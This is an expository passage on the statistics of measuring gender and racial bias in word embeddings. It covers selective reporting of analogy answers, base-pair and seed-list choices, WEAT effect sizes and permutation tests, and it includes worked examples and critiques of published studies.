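### What reading further down does to the evidence

Suppose that 5% of the answers in an unbiased list would look stereotyped to a reader, and 20% of those in a biased list. A researcher who commits in advance to reporting the top answer, and finds that it looks stereotyped, has evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.05, or 4. For a researcher who reads N answers and reports any that looks stereotyped, as for the player who shows the best of N balls, the ratio depends on the chance of finding at least one:

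(1 − 0.80ᴺ) / (1 − 0.95ᴺ)

The last column of the table assumes that bias and no bias started out equally likely.

| Answers read | Chance of at least one, no bias | Chance of at least one, bias | Likelihood ratio | Probability of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.89 | 2.2 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.61 |
| 60 | 0.95 | above 0.999 | 1.05 | 0.51 |

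Six queries with ten answers each give sixty answers, and one stereotyped word among them is almost no evidence of bias. But a stereotyped word in every one of the six lists would be strong evidence, because the chance of that is 0.40⁶, or 0.4%, without bias and about 51% with it, a ratio of about 120. This ratio holds only if the researcher ran exactly six queries. Someone who ran fifteen on an unbiased embedding could expect six lists with a stereotyped word, since 15 × 0.40 is 6, and could then print only those six. The number of queries therefore matters as much as the number of answers read, but papers that print a handful of analogies seldom report how many queries were run.

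Rank is informative too. If the researcher reads from the top and stops at the first stereotyped-looking word, which turns out to be in position N, the ratio is

4 × (0.80/0.95)ᴺ⁻¹

The ratio is 4 if the first such word is the top answer, 2 if it is fifth and 1 if it is ninth. If it is 20th, the ratio is 0.15, which favours the unbiased embedding by more than six to one, because such a word would probably have appeared sooner in a biased list. The same word can count for or against bias depending on its rank, which the author may not have reported.

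These figures assume that the answers are independent and equally likely to look stereotyped, but neither is true of real lists. Nissim and colleagues mention that the top ten answers to "man is to doctor as woman is to X" include "gynecologist", "obstetrician", "ob_gyn" and "midwife", which are closer to one answer than to four. If ten answers carry only as much information as four independent ones, the chance of finding at least one stereotyped word is 19% without bias and 59% with it, and the ratio is 3.2 instead of 2.2. Clustering also makes counting less informative, because four stereotyped answers from one cluster may reflect a single association. The chance of looking stereotyped is probably not constant either, because words far down a list have less to do with the query, so an association that the embedding really contains should show up mostly near the top.

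### Why the ends of a long list look impressive

Another common way to look for bias is to rank words along a direction such as she − he and print the words at each end. Their cosines with the direction look large even when the direction is meaningless.

If a unit vector points in a random direction in 300 dimensions, its cosine with any fixed direction has a standard deviation of about 0.058. This is the square root of 1/300, because the vector's squared cosines with 300 perpendicular axes add up to 1 and so average 1/300. Bolukbasi and colleagues kept 26,377 words, and the largest of that many random cosines should be about 0.24, even though a single random vector would very rarely reach that value, which is just over four standard deviations. The tenth largest should be about 0.19. With the full 3 million entries, the largest would be about 0.29. The ten words at the top of such a list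 will each have a cosine that looks significant on its own, and so will the ten at the bottom.

The largest random cosines in a shorter list are less extreme. Bolukbasi and colleagues computed one of their bias measures on 327 occupations, and the largest of 327 random cosines would be about 0.17. Their measure avoids the problem of extremes because it averages the absolute cosine between each occupation and the gender direction over the whole list. The average was 0.08, compared with 0.046 for random vectors. Occupations therefore lean along the gender direction about 1.7 times as much as random vectors would, which is a clear excess but smaller than a list of the top twelve might suggest.

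Real embeddings are not random, however. In the Google News embedding, Zhang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.13 between randomly chosen words, where random vectors would average 0. For unit vectors, the average cosine between pairs is the squared length of their mean vector, so the mean has a length of about 0.36. The average word therefore has a cosine of about 0.36 with the direction of the mean, well above the most extreme cosine among 26,377 random vectors.

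The departure does not always make cosines larger. A word's squared cosines with any 300 perpendicular directions still average 1/300, so words that spread out more along some directions must spread out less along others. Subtracting "he" from "she" also cancels whatever the two words share, which probably includes much of the component common to all words. So 0.046 could be too low or too high a benchmark for she − he, which we can check by ranking the same occupations along other directions in the same embedding.

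Words that land at the extremes of a ranking by chance should not recur there in an embedding built separately. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked the occupations along the she − he direction in the Google News embedding and again in a GloVe embedding trained on web pages, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.81. This agreement rules out noise as the main explanation, but it doesn't show that the shared pattern is prejudice, because both embeddings would also share any innocent pattern in how English speakers use these words.

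The same paper has a list without this support. Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked the occupations along minorities − whites and reported "parliamentarian", "advocate", "deputy", "chancellor", "legislator" and "lawyer" at the white end, and "butler", "footballer", "socialite" and "crooner" at the minority end. They called this a strong racial stereotype. They may be right, but they gave no cosines, crowd ratings or second embedding for it, and a reader can find a story to explain the words at the two ends of any direction.

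### What the crowd saw in 150 pairs

Bolukbasi and colleagues handled their 150 generated she–he pairs more carefully. Ten U.S.-based crowd workers judged whether each pair made sense as an analogy and whether it reflected a gender stereotype. The paper reports 72 pairs that at least five workers judged appropriate as analogies and 29 that at least five judged stereotypical.

The figure illustrating this result overrepresents stereotyped pairs. It shows 18 of them, such as "sewing–carpentry" and "cupcakes–pizzas", and 6 appropriate pairs, such as "queen–king". Stereotyped pairs therefore make up three quarters of the figure but only about a fifth of the full list. The caption calls the examples illustrative, and the appendix lists all 150 pairs with the votes for each, so readers can check the counts. Few papers on biased analogies provide that much detail.

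The check shows that the published count of stereotyped pairs doesn't match the paper's stated cutoff of five votes. In the appendix, 38 pairs have five or more votes for stereotype, while the published figure of 29 matches a cutoff of six. The published figure of 72 appropriate pairs does match a cutoff of five. The stricter cutoff for stereotypes is a mistake that makes the embedding look less biased. With a cutoff of five for both, a quarter of the pairs are stereotyped.

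The categories also overlap slightly. "Hairdresser–barber" and "gown–blazer" each have six votes for appropriate and five for stereotype, so they count as both. The figure lists "hairdresser–barber" only as a stereotype. Another 42 pairs, including "pink–red" and "violinist–virtuoso", have fewer than five votes in each category.

The larger difficulty is choosing the denominator. Most of the 72 appropriate pairs are like "mother–father" and "actress–actor", which differ in gender by definition. They show that the program found the gender relation, but not that the embedding treats neutral words neutrally. Of the 78 pairs with fewer than five votes for appropriate, 36 (46%) have five or more votes for stereotype. The 25% figure measures how often the program's gendered pairs are stereotypes. Among pairs that aren't simply male and female versions of the same thing, the rate is closer to 46%.

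The instructions to the workers may have raised the number of stereotype votes for some pairs. The questionnaire gave two examples of a stereotype, and one was "doctor : man :: nurse : woman". Seven pairs received nine or ten votes for stereotype, and four of them closely resemble that example: "midwife–doctor", "registered nurse–physician", "nurse–surgeon" and "pediatrician–orthopedic surgeon". The overall result does not depend on these four, since leaving them out lowers the count at six votes only from 29 of 150 (19%) to 25 of 146 (17%). The examples may also have made workers readier to see stereotypes in other pairs, and a recount cannot correct for that. The questionnaire also listed king and queen, brother and sister, and John and Mary as examples of appropriate analogies, and all three pairs were among the 150 that the workers rated.

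Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated the exercise after removing the gender component from neutral words. A majority of workers called 6% of the 150 new pairs the program generated stereotyped, down from 19%. The comparison is more informative than either figure alone, because a questionnaire that made workers too ready to see stereotypes should have affected both lists. The two rates are close to the 5% and 20% assumed in the arithmetic above, but they are only a rough guide to other lists, since the altered embedding may still contain stereotypes and the program was searching for gendered pairs.

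The appendix sorts the pairs by the number of votes for stereotype and omits the program's own scores, so a reader cannot see whether the stereotyped pairs ranked near the top or the bottom of the 150. The paper's list of occupations is better because it shows the twelve most extreme words at each end in order, and the team notes in the caption that it left out words such as "businesswoman", whose spelling reveals the gender.

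### Whoever reports the Nth result prints all N

Printing the whole list restores the information that picking destroys. Under the same assumptions as before, with ten answers of which k look stereotyped, the likelihood ratio is

4ᵏ × (0.80/0.95)¹⁰⁻ᵏ

| Stereotyped answers in the top ten | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 19 |

A reader who knows only that the top ten contained at least one stereotyped word can use only the ratio of 2.2. A reader with the whole list may find that the word was the only one, which is very weak evidence against bias, or that it was one of three, which is strong evidence for it. Reporting the whole list can therefore strengthen a finding as well as weaken it. Because related answers come in clusters, the true ratios are less extreme than these.

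The list also puts the reported word in context. For the query "muslim is to regressive as christian is to ...", the top five answers include "progressive", "liberal" and "neoliberal", while "conservative" has an average rank of 9.2. The program was returning political words of every kind, but reporting only "conservative" can make the result seem like a contrast between two religions.

Nissim and colleagues accept that weighing a large set of answers for bias can make sense, but they say that anyone who reports the Nth answer should print at least the top N. The author should also give the query's settings and the scores, because the scores show whether the reported word stood out or was nearly level with its neighbours. Every other query the author ran should be reported too, including those that returned nothing of interest. Printing the top N adds only a word or two for "terrorist", but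 it would add about 210 for "servicemen", and an author unwilling to print them should not report that word.

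## Choosing word pairs and word lists

Printing a whole ranked list prevents researchers from choosing which results to show, but they have still chosen the words that define the scale. They must choose "he" or "man" to represent men when testing whether "surgeon" leans towards men, and write a list of arts words when testing whether an embedding links women with the arts. Other reasonable choices often change the size of the measured bias and sometimes reverse its direction.

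### Four scores and the words they need

The simplest score is the projection on a base pair, two words such as "she" and "he" whose difference stands for gender. For a word w and a base pair (x, y), with every vector scaled to length 1, it is

w · (x − y) = cos(w, x) − cos(w, y)

A positive score means w leans towards x. In the seven-word embedding used earlier, the pair woman–man gives "nurse" a score of 0.99 − 0.71 = 0.28, "engineer" −0.28 and "teacher" 0.

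Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, proposed a variant called the relational inner product association, or RIPA. It leaves the vectors at their original lengths and scales only the difference:

w · (x − y) / |x − y|

For the same projection, a longer vector therefore has a RIPA further from zero. "Nurse" and "queen" both get a RIPA of 1.41 in the toy embedding, although their projections are 0.28 and 0.22.

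Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg's neighbourhood measure takes a word's 100 nearest neighbours from a set of gender-neutral words, uses the projection to label each neighbour as leaning female or male, and subtracts the male share from the female share. A word with 60 female-leaning and 40 male-leaning neighbours scores 0.20.

The fourth score compares lists. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). The researcher supplies two lists of target words, X and Y, such as arts words and science words, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as female and male terms. Each target word gets a score equal to its average cosine with A minus its average cosine with B:

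s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

The effect size is then

d = (mean s over X − mean s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over all the target words)

A permutation test, which reshuffles the target words between X and Y, supplies a p-value.

For a small example, we can add "programmer" at (3, 4) to the toy embedding. Let X be nurse and teacher, Y be programmer and engineer, A be woman, and B be man.

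| Target word | Cosine with woman | Cosine with man | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| teacher | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| programmer | 0.82 | 0.95 | −0.13 |
| engineer | 0.71 | 0.99 | −0.28 |

The means are 0.14 for X and −0.20 for Y, a difference of 0.35. Dividing this by the standard deviation of the four scores, 0.21, gives an effect size of 1.67. If every score were a hundredth as large, the effect size would still be 1.67, because the difference and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor.

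### Changing the base pair

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the first three scores depend on the base pair. They scored 320 professions in the Google News embedding with each of the ten pairs that Bolukbasi and colleagues used, and checked whether the pairs agreed on which professions lean female and which lean male. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also measured agreement between each profession and its plural or all-capitals form, using the 230 professions that have every form in the embedding.

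| Score | Agreement across ten pairs | Professions with the same direction for all ten | Changes of pair that moved the score by at least one standard deviation | Agreement of singular and plural | Agreement of lower case and capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 0.45 | about a quarter | 69% | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| RIPA | 0.42 | about a quarter | 66% | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.29 | under 15% | 71% | 0.56 | 0.40 |

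For about three quarters of the professions, a researcher could report either a male or a female lean just by choosing the word pair. On RIPA, for example, "surgeon" leans male with she–he and female with woman–man. Switching between singular and plural can also reverse the result. On the projection with she–he, "surgeon" leans male but "surgeons" leans female.

This is less surprising given the angle between gender pairs' difference vectors. Their average cosine of 0.5, mentioned earlier, corresponds to 60 degrees. A random vector's projections onto two differences at that angle have opposite signs one time in three (60/180). If female and male labels are equally common, kappas of 0.42 and 0.45 correspond to disagreement on about 28% of professions, only slightly less than for random vectors.

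Counting changes of direction can exaggerate the disagreement between pairs, however, because a profession that scores 0.001 with one pair and −0.001 with another has barely changed. Zhang and colleagues' count of large shifts avoids this problem, but it measures shifts against the standard deviation of 48,088 ordinary words. Two unrelated draws from a bell-shaped distribution differ by at least one standard deviation only 48% of the time, so shifts as frequent as 66–71% can occur only if professions are more spread out than ordinary words. Measured against the spread among professions, the shifts would look smaller. All ten pairs also agreed on the direction of a quarter of the professions, compared with the 0.2% expected if directions were assigned at random. The pairs do share a signal, but it's too weak to be reliable for most individual professions.

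Some word pairs capture gender better than others. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 26 animal names of known gender, in 13 pairs such as "hen" and "rooster". The projection on she–he put 20 names on the correct side, while female–male got 14 right, about as many as guessing would. They also tested traits from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, a 1974 list of qualities that Americans considered desirable in women or in men. Agreement between the projection and the inventory was 0.45 with mother–father, 0.35 with she–he and 0.07 with woman–man. Low agreement is harder to interpret than a misplaced animal name, because the embedding may simply lack a stereotype from 1974. But researchers could choose mother–father if they wanted to find the stereotypes or woman–man if they didn't, and call either pair an obvious choice.

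Even capitalizing a word pair can change the result. Projections on gal–guy and Gal–Guy agreed on the direction of professions barely more than chance (0.03), though those on she–he and She–He agreed fairly well (0.65).

Ethayarajh and colleagues presented RIPA as robust to the choice of pair. They argued that replacing man–woman with king–queen would make a negligible difference if the two pairs have roughly the same difference vector. When Zhang and colleagues made this replacement, 91 of the 320 professions changed direction. The argument may be sound, but real pairs don't meet its condition. Changing the formula mattered less than changing the pair, since RIPA and the projection agreed at 0.83 when the pair was held fixed.

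### When the pairs are averaged

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) report a more reassuring result in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*. They trained embeddings on two Reddit forums and a set of Wikipedia articles, using two training programs and 32 random starting points for each combination. They scored words with 23 gender pairs and the same three formulas.

Most words and most pairs scored similarly across different random starts, so random variation between training runs is a minor concern, at least for common words. The 23 pairs also passed a standard test of internal consistency, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well a set of items works as one scale. By convention, an alpha of 0.7 is acceptable.

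This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but alpha rises with the number of items. For k items with equal variances and an average correlation of r,

alpha = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With 23 pairs, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough for an alpha of 0.7. Pairs that hardly agree with one another can therefore produce a reliable average, just as a long exam can be reliable even though each question is a poor test of the student. Both results support averaging over many pairs rather than reporting only one.

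Du and colleagues also found low agreement between the three formulas, although the formulas' scores for the same words were still strongly correlated (0.84 to 0.92). The choice of training program accounted for 43% of the variation in how well the formulas agreed on a word, far more than the word's own properties did.

Consistency also has limits, as Du and colleagues acknowledge. A set of word pairs can give perfectly consistent results and still measure something other than prejudice.

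### One word per list, and longer lists

With WEAT the researcher has four lists to fill, and the least reliable version has one word in each. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the effect size is then always as large as it can be. If the two target words score s₁ and s₂, the numerator is s₁ − s₂. The standard deviation of two numbers is half the distance between them, so

d = (s₁ − s₂) / (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) = 2 or −2

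Any two words show a maximal bias in one direction or the other, however small the difference between them. The only exception is an exact tie, for which d is undefined.

To show what this permits, Ethayarajh and colleagues compared household objects and pets.

| Target words | Attribute words | s₁ − s₂ | Effect size | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| door, curtain | masculine, feminine | 0.021 | 2.0 | "door" is more male |
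| door, curtain | woman, man | 0.071 | 2.0 | "door" is more female |
| dog, cat | masculine, feminine | 0.063 | 2.0 | "dog" is more male |
| dog, cat | womanly, manly | 0.001 | 2.0 | "dog" is more female |

Swapping the attribute words reverses the finding, and a difference of 0.001 gives the same effect size as one of 0.071. The p-value is 0 in all four rows, but this means little because two words can be arranged in only two ways. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these attribute words to get the results they wanted. The table therefore shows that such reversals are possible, but Zhang and colleagues' results for professions are a better guide to how common they are.

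Part of the problem carries over to longer lists. For two target lists of equal length, let Δ be the difference between their means and V the average variance of the scores within each list. The effect size can then be written as

d = Δ / √(V + Δ²/4)

With one word per list, V is zero and d is 2. With more words, V is almost never zero, so d falls below 2 by an amount that depends on how V compares with Δ². *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings* (Schröder, Schulz and colleagues, 2024) proves that d stays between −2 and 2 for lists of any length, and that it reaches those limits only when all the words within each list have the same score. A large effect size therefore shows that the two lists separate cleanly, but it doesn't measure how far apart they are. A researcher can also raise it by dropping words whose scores don't fit with the rest of their list.

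Longer lists make it much less likely that the effect size will reach its maximum by chance. If we randomly split 2n target words into two lists of n, the typical (root-mean-square) effect size is 2/√(2n − 1). That is 2 for one word per list, 1.15 for two, 0.52 for eight and 0.29 for twenty-five. Psychologists conventionally call an effect size of 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but with eight words per list, a random split typically produces a "medium" effect. Caliskan and colleagues report the conventional labels for the human studies and caution that their own numbers don't have the same interpretation.

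Word lists can hide an association as well as create one. In the toy embedding, let X be nurse and engineer, and Y be queen and king. Each list has one word that leans female and one that leans male by the same amount, so both means and the effect size are zero, even though none of the four words is neutral. Schröder and colleagues proved this in general and concluded that an effect size of 0 can't show that an embedding is unbiased. Researchers can guard against both problems by printing every target word's score beside the effect size. Readers can then see whether the lists differ by 0.35 or 0.0035, and whether one or two words produce most of the difference.

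### Where word lists come from

Seed words are the words a researcher lists to represent a group or trait. In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 sets of seed words from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias and looked for the reasons behind each choice. Some papers used several sources for their seed words.

| Source of the seed words | Papers |
|---|---|
| Extracted from the text under study | 7 |
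| Reused from earlier bias research | 7 |
| Borrowed from psychology and other social sciences | 6 |
| Picked by hand | 5 |
| Adapted from dictionaries and similar resources | 3 |
| Crowd-sourced | 2 |
| Drawn from population data | 2 |

Many papers gave no reason for their choice. In one case Antoniak and Mimno could not find the full list, and in several they could not tell which list was used in which experiment.

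They then considered a scholar who wants to know whether reviewers write about women more negatively in some genres of book than in others. They trained embeddings on 20 random resamples each of two collections, reviews of romance novels and reviews of history and biography. They then measured how close each of six published seed sets for "female" was to the average of a list of unpleasant words. The results were similar across the six sets in the romance reviews but varied widely in the history and biography reviews. The two genres looked alike with some sets and clearly different with others, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on which set they used. The Google News embedding showed similar variation.

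The six sets are not equally good, though. One begins "woman, girl, she, mother", while another begins "baker, counselor, nanny, librarians, socialite", a list of jobs that people associate with women. Nobody should expect nannies and socialites to be as close to unpleasant words as mothers are, so some of the variation comes from lists that measure different things under one label. This is a reason to read the lists before comparing the numbers, which readers can't do if a paper prints only the label "female".

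van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues (2022), in *[Re] Badder Seeds*, repeated Antoniak and Mimno's work. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt everything from the paper and a long correspondence with Antoniak. They reproduced most of the results, including the wide variation between seed sets for "female". Antoniak and Mimno had shown, using Wikipedia articles, that when two seed sets are very similar, the direction between them captures less of how their words differ. van der Togt and colleagues found the same pattern in Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, but in the book reviews it was nearly absent or slightly reversed. They used the same texts and lists as the original, so their agreement confirms the calculations but doesn't show how other texts would behave.

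A word list validated on one body of text may need validating again on another. Du and colleagues checked whether the eight mathematics words from one of Caliskan and colleagues' tests behave as a single scale. The words did so on a Reddit forum about science, but on a forum about history their consistency was low and depended heavily on the formula and training program.

The order of the words can also matter, because Bolukbasi and colleagues' method of finding a gender direction needs matched pairs. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners, the single dominant direction disappeared. But with pairs for social class, such as "richest" and "poorest", shuffling produced a direction that explained more of the variation than the one from the intended pairs. Pleasant and unpleasant words have no natural partners, so any pairing of them is another arbitrary choice.

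### Ways of choosing

Hand-picking gives a researcher the most control, and often the most precise lists, because somebody who knows the texts can leave out words with misleading second meanings. It also makes the result easiest to steer. In the WEAT example, a researcher could drop "teacher" from the caring jobs for the plausible reason that it "isn't really gendered", and this would raise the effect size. Hand-picked lists are much more convincing if the researcher fixed them before computing any scores.

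Crowd-sourcing lets people with no stake in the result choose the words, and it can pick up current stereotypes that a researcher would miss. But the crowd may build those stereotypes into the word lists used to measure bias. Antoniak and Mimno found a published list for "ugliness" that included "fat", "overweight" and "wrinkled". A study using this list might find that a group is close to ugliness when the texts only mention that group's age or weight. A list for "domestic work" was circular in the same way, because it contained "mom" and "mum", which guarantees a link with women.

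Word lists drawn from population data, such as censuses and records of baby names, follow a published rule that anyone can reapply. But the rule can fit the concept poorly. Antoniak and Mimno tested lists of surnames meant to represent Black and white Americans, and both lists contained "Harris" and "Robinson". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well a direction separates two lists, the surname lists scored 0.05, while lists of career and family words scored 0.93. These sources are also mostly American, so they may not suit English-language text by writers from other countries.

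Borrowing a word list from psychology or an earlier bias paper does the most to prevent steering, because the researcher didn't write the list. But the researcher can still choose among lists, and 178 sets are already in print. Antoniak and Mimno mainly complain that researchers treat earlier publication as a substitute for checking. For example, the list of unpleasant words that Caliskan and colleagues borrowed includes "jail", "poverty" and "cancer", which may appear more often near some groups' names for reasons other than dislike.

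### How much the borrowed lists fixed

Caliskan and colleagues set out to repeat the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair concepts, such as flowers with pleasant words. In a 2016 draft, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan), they wrote that they had "never invented our own basket of words". The supplement to the published paper gives every list with its source, and most of the sources are psychology papers from 1998 and 2002. GloVe, the embedding Caliskan and colleagues used, dates from 2014, so the psychologists can't have chosen words such as "caress" and "vomit" for their positions in it. This rules out the most damaging kind of selection, in which a researcher tries words until the embedding gives the desired answer.

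It still left several decisions open. The first was which psychological tests to repeat. In the published paper, the team says it chose tests that measured general social attitudes, rather than those of particular subgroups, and that had word lists, not just pictures. The draft was vaguer. In it, the team described the results as a sample it found persuasive and said it had not picked them for their effect sizes.

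The draft had eight WEAT results, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reported that all of them replicated in a second embedding, Google News. For completeness, the published version added the only two other tests for which they could find suitable word lists. One of these compared young and old people's names and had an effect size of 1.21 in GloVe but −0.08 in Google News. It is the only one of the ten tests that failed to replicate in Google News, and readers know about it because the team reported every test that met the rule.

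The second decision was which lists to combine. One study they followed was a field experiment in which researchers sent employers identical résumés with different names. It supplied names but no pleasant or unpleasant words, so Caliskan and colleagues took those from elsewhere. They tried both the 25-word lists from 1998 and the 8-word lists from 2002, and reported both results. They also used the names from the original psychological test, which makes three tests of the claim that European American names are closer to pleasant words than African American names are.

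| Names | Words in each attribute list | Effect size, GloVe | Effect size, Google News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological test | 25 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
| Résumé experiment | 25 | 1.50 | 1.24 |
| Résumé experiment | 8 | 1.28 | 0.72 |

All six numbers have the same sign, so no choice among these lists would have reversed the finding. But they range from 0.58 to 1.50, so an author who reported only one could have made the association look moderate or close to the maximum. The shorter list, used in the bottom row, contains neither "jail" nor "poverty", and its unpleasant words are mostly general terms, such as "horrible" and "nasty". The association is smaller with this list but still present, so "jail" and "poverty" can't fully explain it, though they may contribute.

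The third decision was how to handle missing words. Some of the African American names were too rare to appear in GloVe, so Caliskan and colleagues deleted them and removed the same number of European American names at random. In the psychological test, this cut each list from 50 names to 32. Random deletion is fair, but this was only one of many possible random selections, and the team could have repeated it to show how much the effect size varies. Deleting rare names may also change what the list represents, since the remaining names are the ones people write about most.

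Two further tests in the paper used lists that the team assembled from government data. For occupations, they reduced titles such as "chemical engineer" to a single word and dropped those they couldn't reduce. For first names that both sexes use, they removed the 20% whose vectors looked least like names. Both steps are sensible and described in the supplement, but the team made these decisions itself instead of borrowing them from psychologists. Caliskan and colleagues also designed WEAT for this study, so borrowing word lists for other tests didn't restrict their choice of formula.

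## Comparing a result with chance and with neutral words

Researchers have less room to steer a result when they use existing word lists, but an effect size still means little on its own. It is almost never exactly zero, even in an embedding without the bias being tested. To judge an effect size of 0.6, a reader needs to know what effect sizes the same procedure produces by chance and for words unrelated to the stereotype.

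### What the permutation test shuffles

Caliskan and colleagues used a permutation test to calculate a p-value for each WEAT result. The earlier toy example is small enough to do this test by hand. It had "nurse" and "teacher" in one target list, "programmer" and "engineer" in the other, and "woman" and "man" as attribute words.

1. Take the score of each target word: 0.28 for nurse, 0 for teacher, −0.13 for programmer and −0.28 for engineer.
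2. Add up each list and subtract: 0.28 − (−0.41) = 0.69.
3. Pool the four words and divide them into a first and a second pair in every possible way. There are six ways, and they give ±0.69, ±0.43 and ±0.13.
4. Count the divisions that give at least the real value. Only the real one does, so the p-value is 1/6, or 0.17.

The effect size in this example was 1.67, close to the maximum of 2, but with two words per list the p-value cannot be lower than about 0.17. Three words per list allow 20 divisions and a minimum p-value of 0.05. Eight words per list allow 12,870 divisions, and twenty-five allow about 126 trillion.

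The 126 trillion divisions are too many to count. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019), by Chandler May and colleagues, reports that Caliskan and colleagues' code instead drew 100,000 at random, fitted a normal curve to the results and read the p-value off the curve's tail. A p-value of 10⁻⁷ therefore relies on the curve fitting far out in the tail, where 100,000 draws are too few to test it. May and colleagues use every division when there are 100,000 or fewer. They also count ties, including the real division itself, whereas the original formula counts only divisions that score higher than the real one. This difference explains how "door" and "curtain" could get a p-value of 0, which becomes 0.5 when the real division is counted.

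The test shuffles only the labels on the target words. The embedding, the attribute words and each target word's score stay the same, so a small p-value is evidence about these attribute words only. Suppose "jail" is on the unpleasant list and lies near one group's names because of crime reporting. Every shuffle uses the same list, so the p-value can be tiny even if "jail" produces the whole difference. The test also cannot show that "surgeon" leans male when gender is measured with she–he and female when it is measured with woman–man.

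The calculation also leaves out any lists the researcher tried and dropped. Someone who tries fourteen unrelated pairs of attribute lists on an unbiased embedding has a 51% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁴) of getting at least one p-value under 0.05, and the published test will not show the other thirteen. A large p-value does not prove that an embedding is unbiased either, because, as Schröder and colleagues point out, WEAT can confirm that a stereotype exists but cannot prove that it does not.

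### Measuring ordinary words as well

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024) write in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* that many bias studies measure only stereotype words. Their main example is the score Manzini and colleagues used to evaluate their method for removing bias. This score is the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between words for groups, such as "rabbi" and "mosque", and words from stereotypes, such as "greedy" and "violent". For religion in the Reddit embedding it was 0.859, and Manzini and colleagues treated the shortfall from 1 as bias. But that distance is a cosine of only 0.14, and they did not measure how close religious words are to ordinary words.

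Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak added two lists of control words, one of neutral words, such as "ballpark", "hamburger" and "velociraptor", and one of words about human life that carry no stereotype, such as "walk", "breakfast" and "birthday". They also separated two kinds of word pairs that the original score averages together: those that match a group with a stereotype about it ("jew" and "greedy") and those that match it with a stereotype about another group ("quran" and "greedy"). The table shows how many word pairs in the Reddit embedding had a cosine further from zero than the average that Manzini and colleagues took as a sign of bias.

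| Attribute words | Religion | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotype of the same group | 64% | 53% | 67% |
| Stereotype of another group | 57% | 47% | 61% |
| Human control words | 45% | 13% | 33% |
| Neutral control words | 44% | 4% | 54% |

For religion, 44% of the pairs with neutral words have a cosine beyond 0.14, so such a value is unremarkable. For gender, about half of the stereotype words pass that limit and few control words do, but stereotypes of the opposite sex pass it nearly as often as stereotypes of the same sex. The gender score mostly reflects that job titles lie near words like "he" and "aunt", whichever sex the job suggests.

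The comparison is a little unfair to the original score because it compares single pairs with a limit that is an average, taken over 165 pairs for religion. Single cosines vary widely, so many would exceed 0.14 even in a list that averaged zero. The average for the control words is a better basis for comparison.

### A simulated world without bias

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak also argue that WEAT creates false confidence by averaging twice, first over attribute words and then over target words. To simulate a null model with eight words in each of the four lists, they drew all 256 cosines at random from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, about the spread they had seen among neutral words. One simulated data set had an effect size of 1.27 and a permutation p-value of 0.0086, although a plot of its cosines showed no obvious pattern.

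They acknowledge that they picked an unusual data set for this illustration, so it is poor evidence against the test. About one unbiased data set in a hundred should have a p-value below 0.01, so anyone who looks through enough simulations will find one. The test is at fault only if such results are much more common than that.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak report that in 10,000 simulations, about 38% of data sets had an effect size at least as extreme as 1.27. This figure cannot be right for WEAT as Caliskan and colleagues defined it. With eight words per list, the typical effect size from random labels is 0.52, and 1.27 is about two and a half times that. The exact rate follows from the formula given earlier, d = Δ/√(V + Δ²/4). If d is 1.27, then Δ/√V is 1.64. Multiplying by √3.5 converts this to 3.08 on the scale of a t-test, the standard comparison of two group means. For two groups of eight,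 a value at least that far from zero occurs by chance 0.8% of the time. The rate is 0.6% with the slightly larger standard deviation that Caliskan and colleagues' code uses.

Other numbers in the paper are consistent with the lower rate. The permutation p-value was 0.0086, and in the same 10,000 simulations the difference before standardizing had a p-value of 0.01. The axis on the plot of simulated effect sizes runs to 5, although an effect size cannot exceed 2. A rate of 38% would require the effect sizes to spread nearly three times as widely as the definition implies, so the simulation probably computed something other than the effect size as defined.

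Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak are more convincing when they argue that readers can't tell from the effect size how small the underlying difference is. The effect size of 1.27 comes from a difference of only about 0.05 in cosine similarity.

There is also a better reason to distrust small p-values, which a simulation with independent cosines cannot capture. The words in a target list usually come from one topic, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Shuffling breaks up the topics and therefore understates how far apart two topics can land without any bias. If scores within a list of n words have a correlation of ρ for such reasons, the t statistic spreads out more than it should by a factor of

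√(1 + nρ/(1 − ρ))

With eight words per list, a correlation of 0.1 between words in the same list raises the false alarm rate of a one-sided 5% test to about 11%, and a correlation of 0.3 raises it to about 21%. A researcher can check for this by running the same test on pairs of topics with no gender stereotype, such as minerals and fish, or spices and weather. If a third of these pairs differ as much as mathematics and the arts do, the result for mathematics and the arts is unremarkable, even if its p-value is low.

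### Four kinds of attribute word

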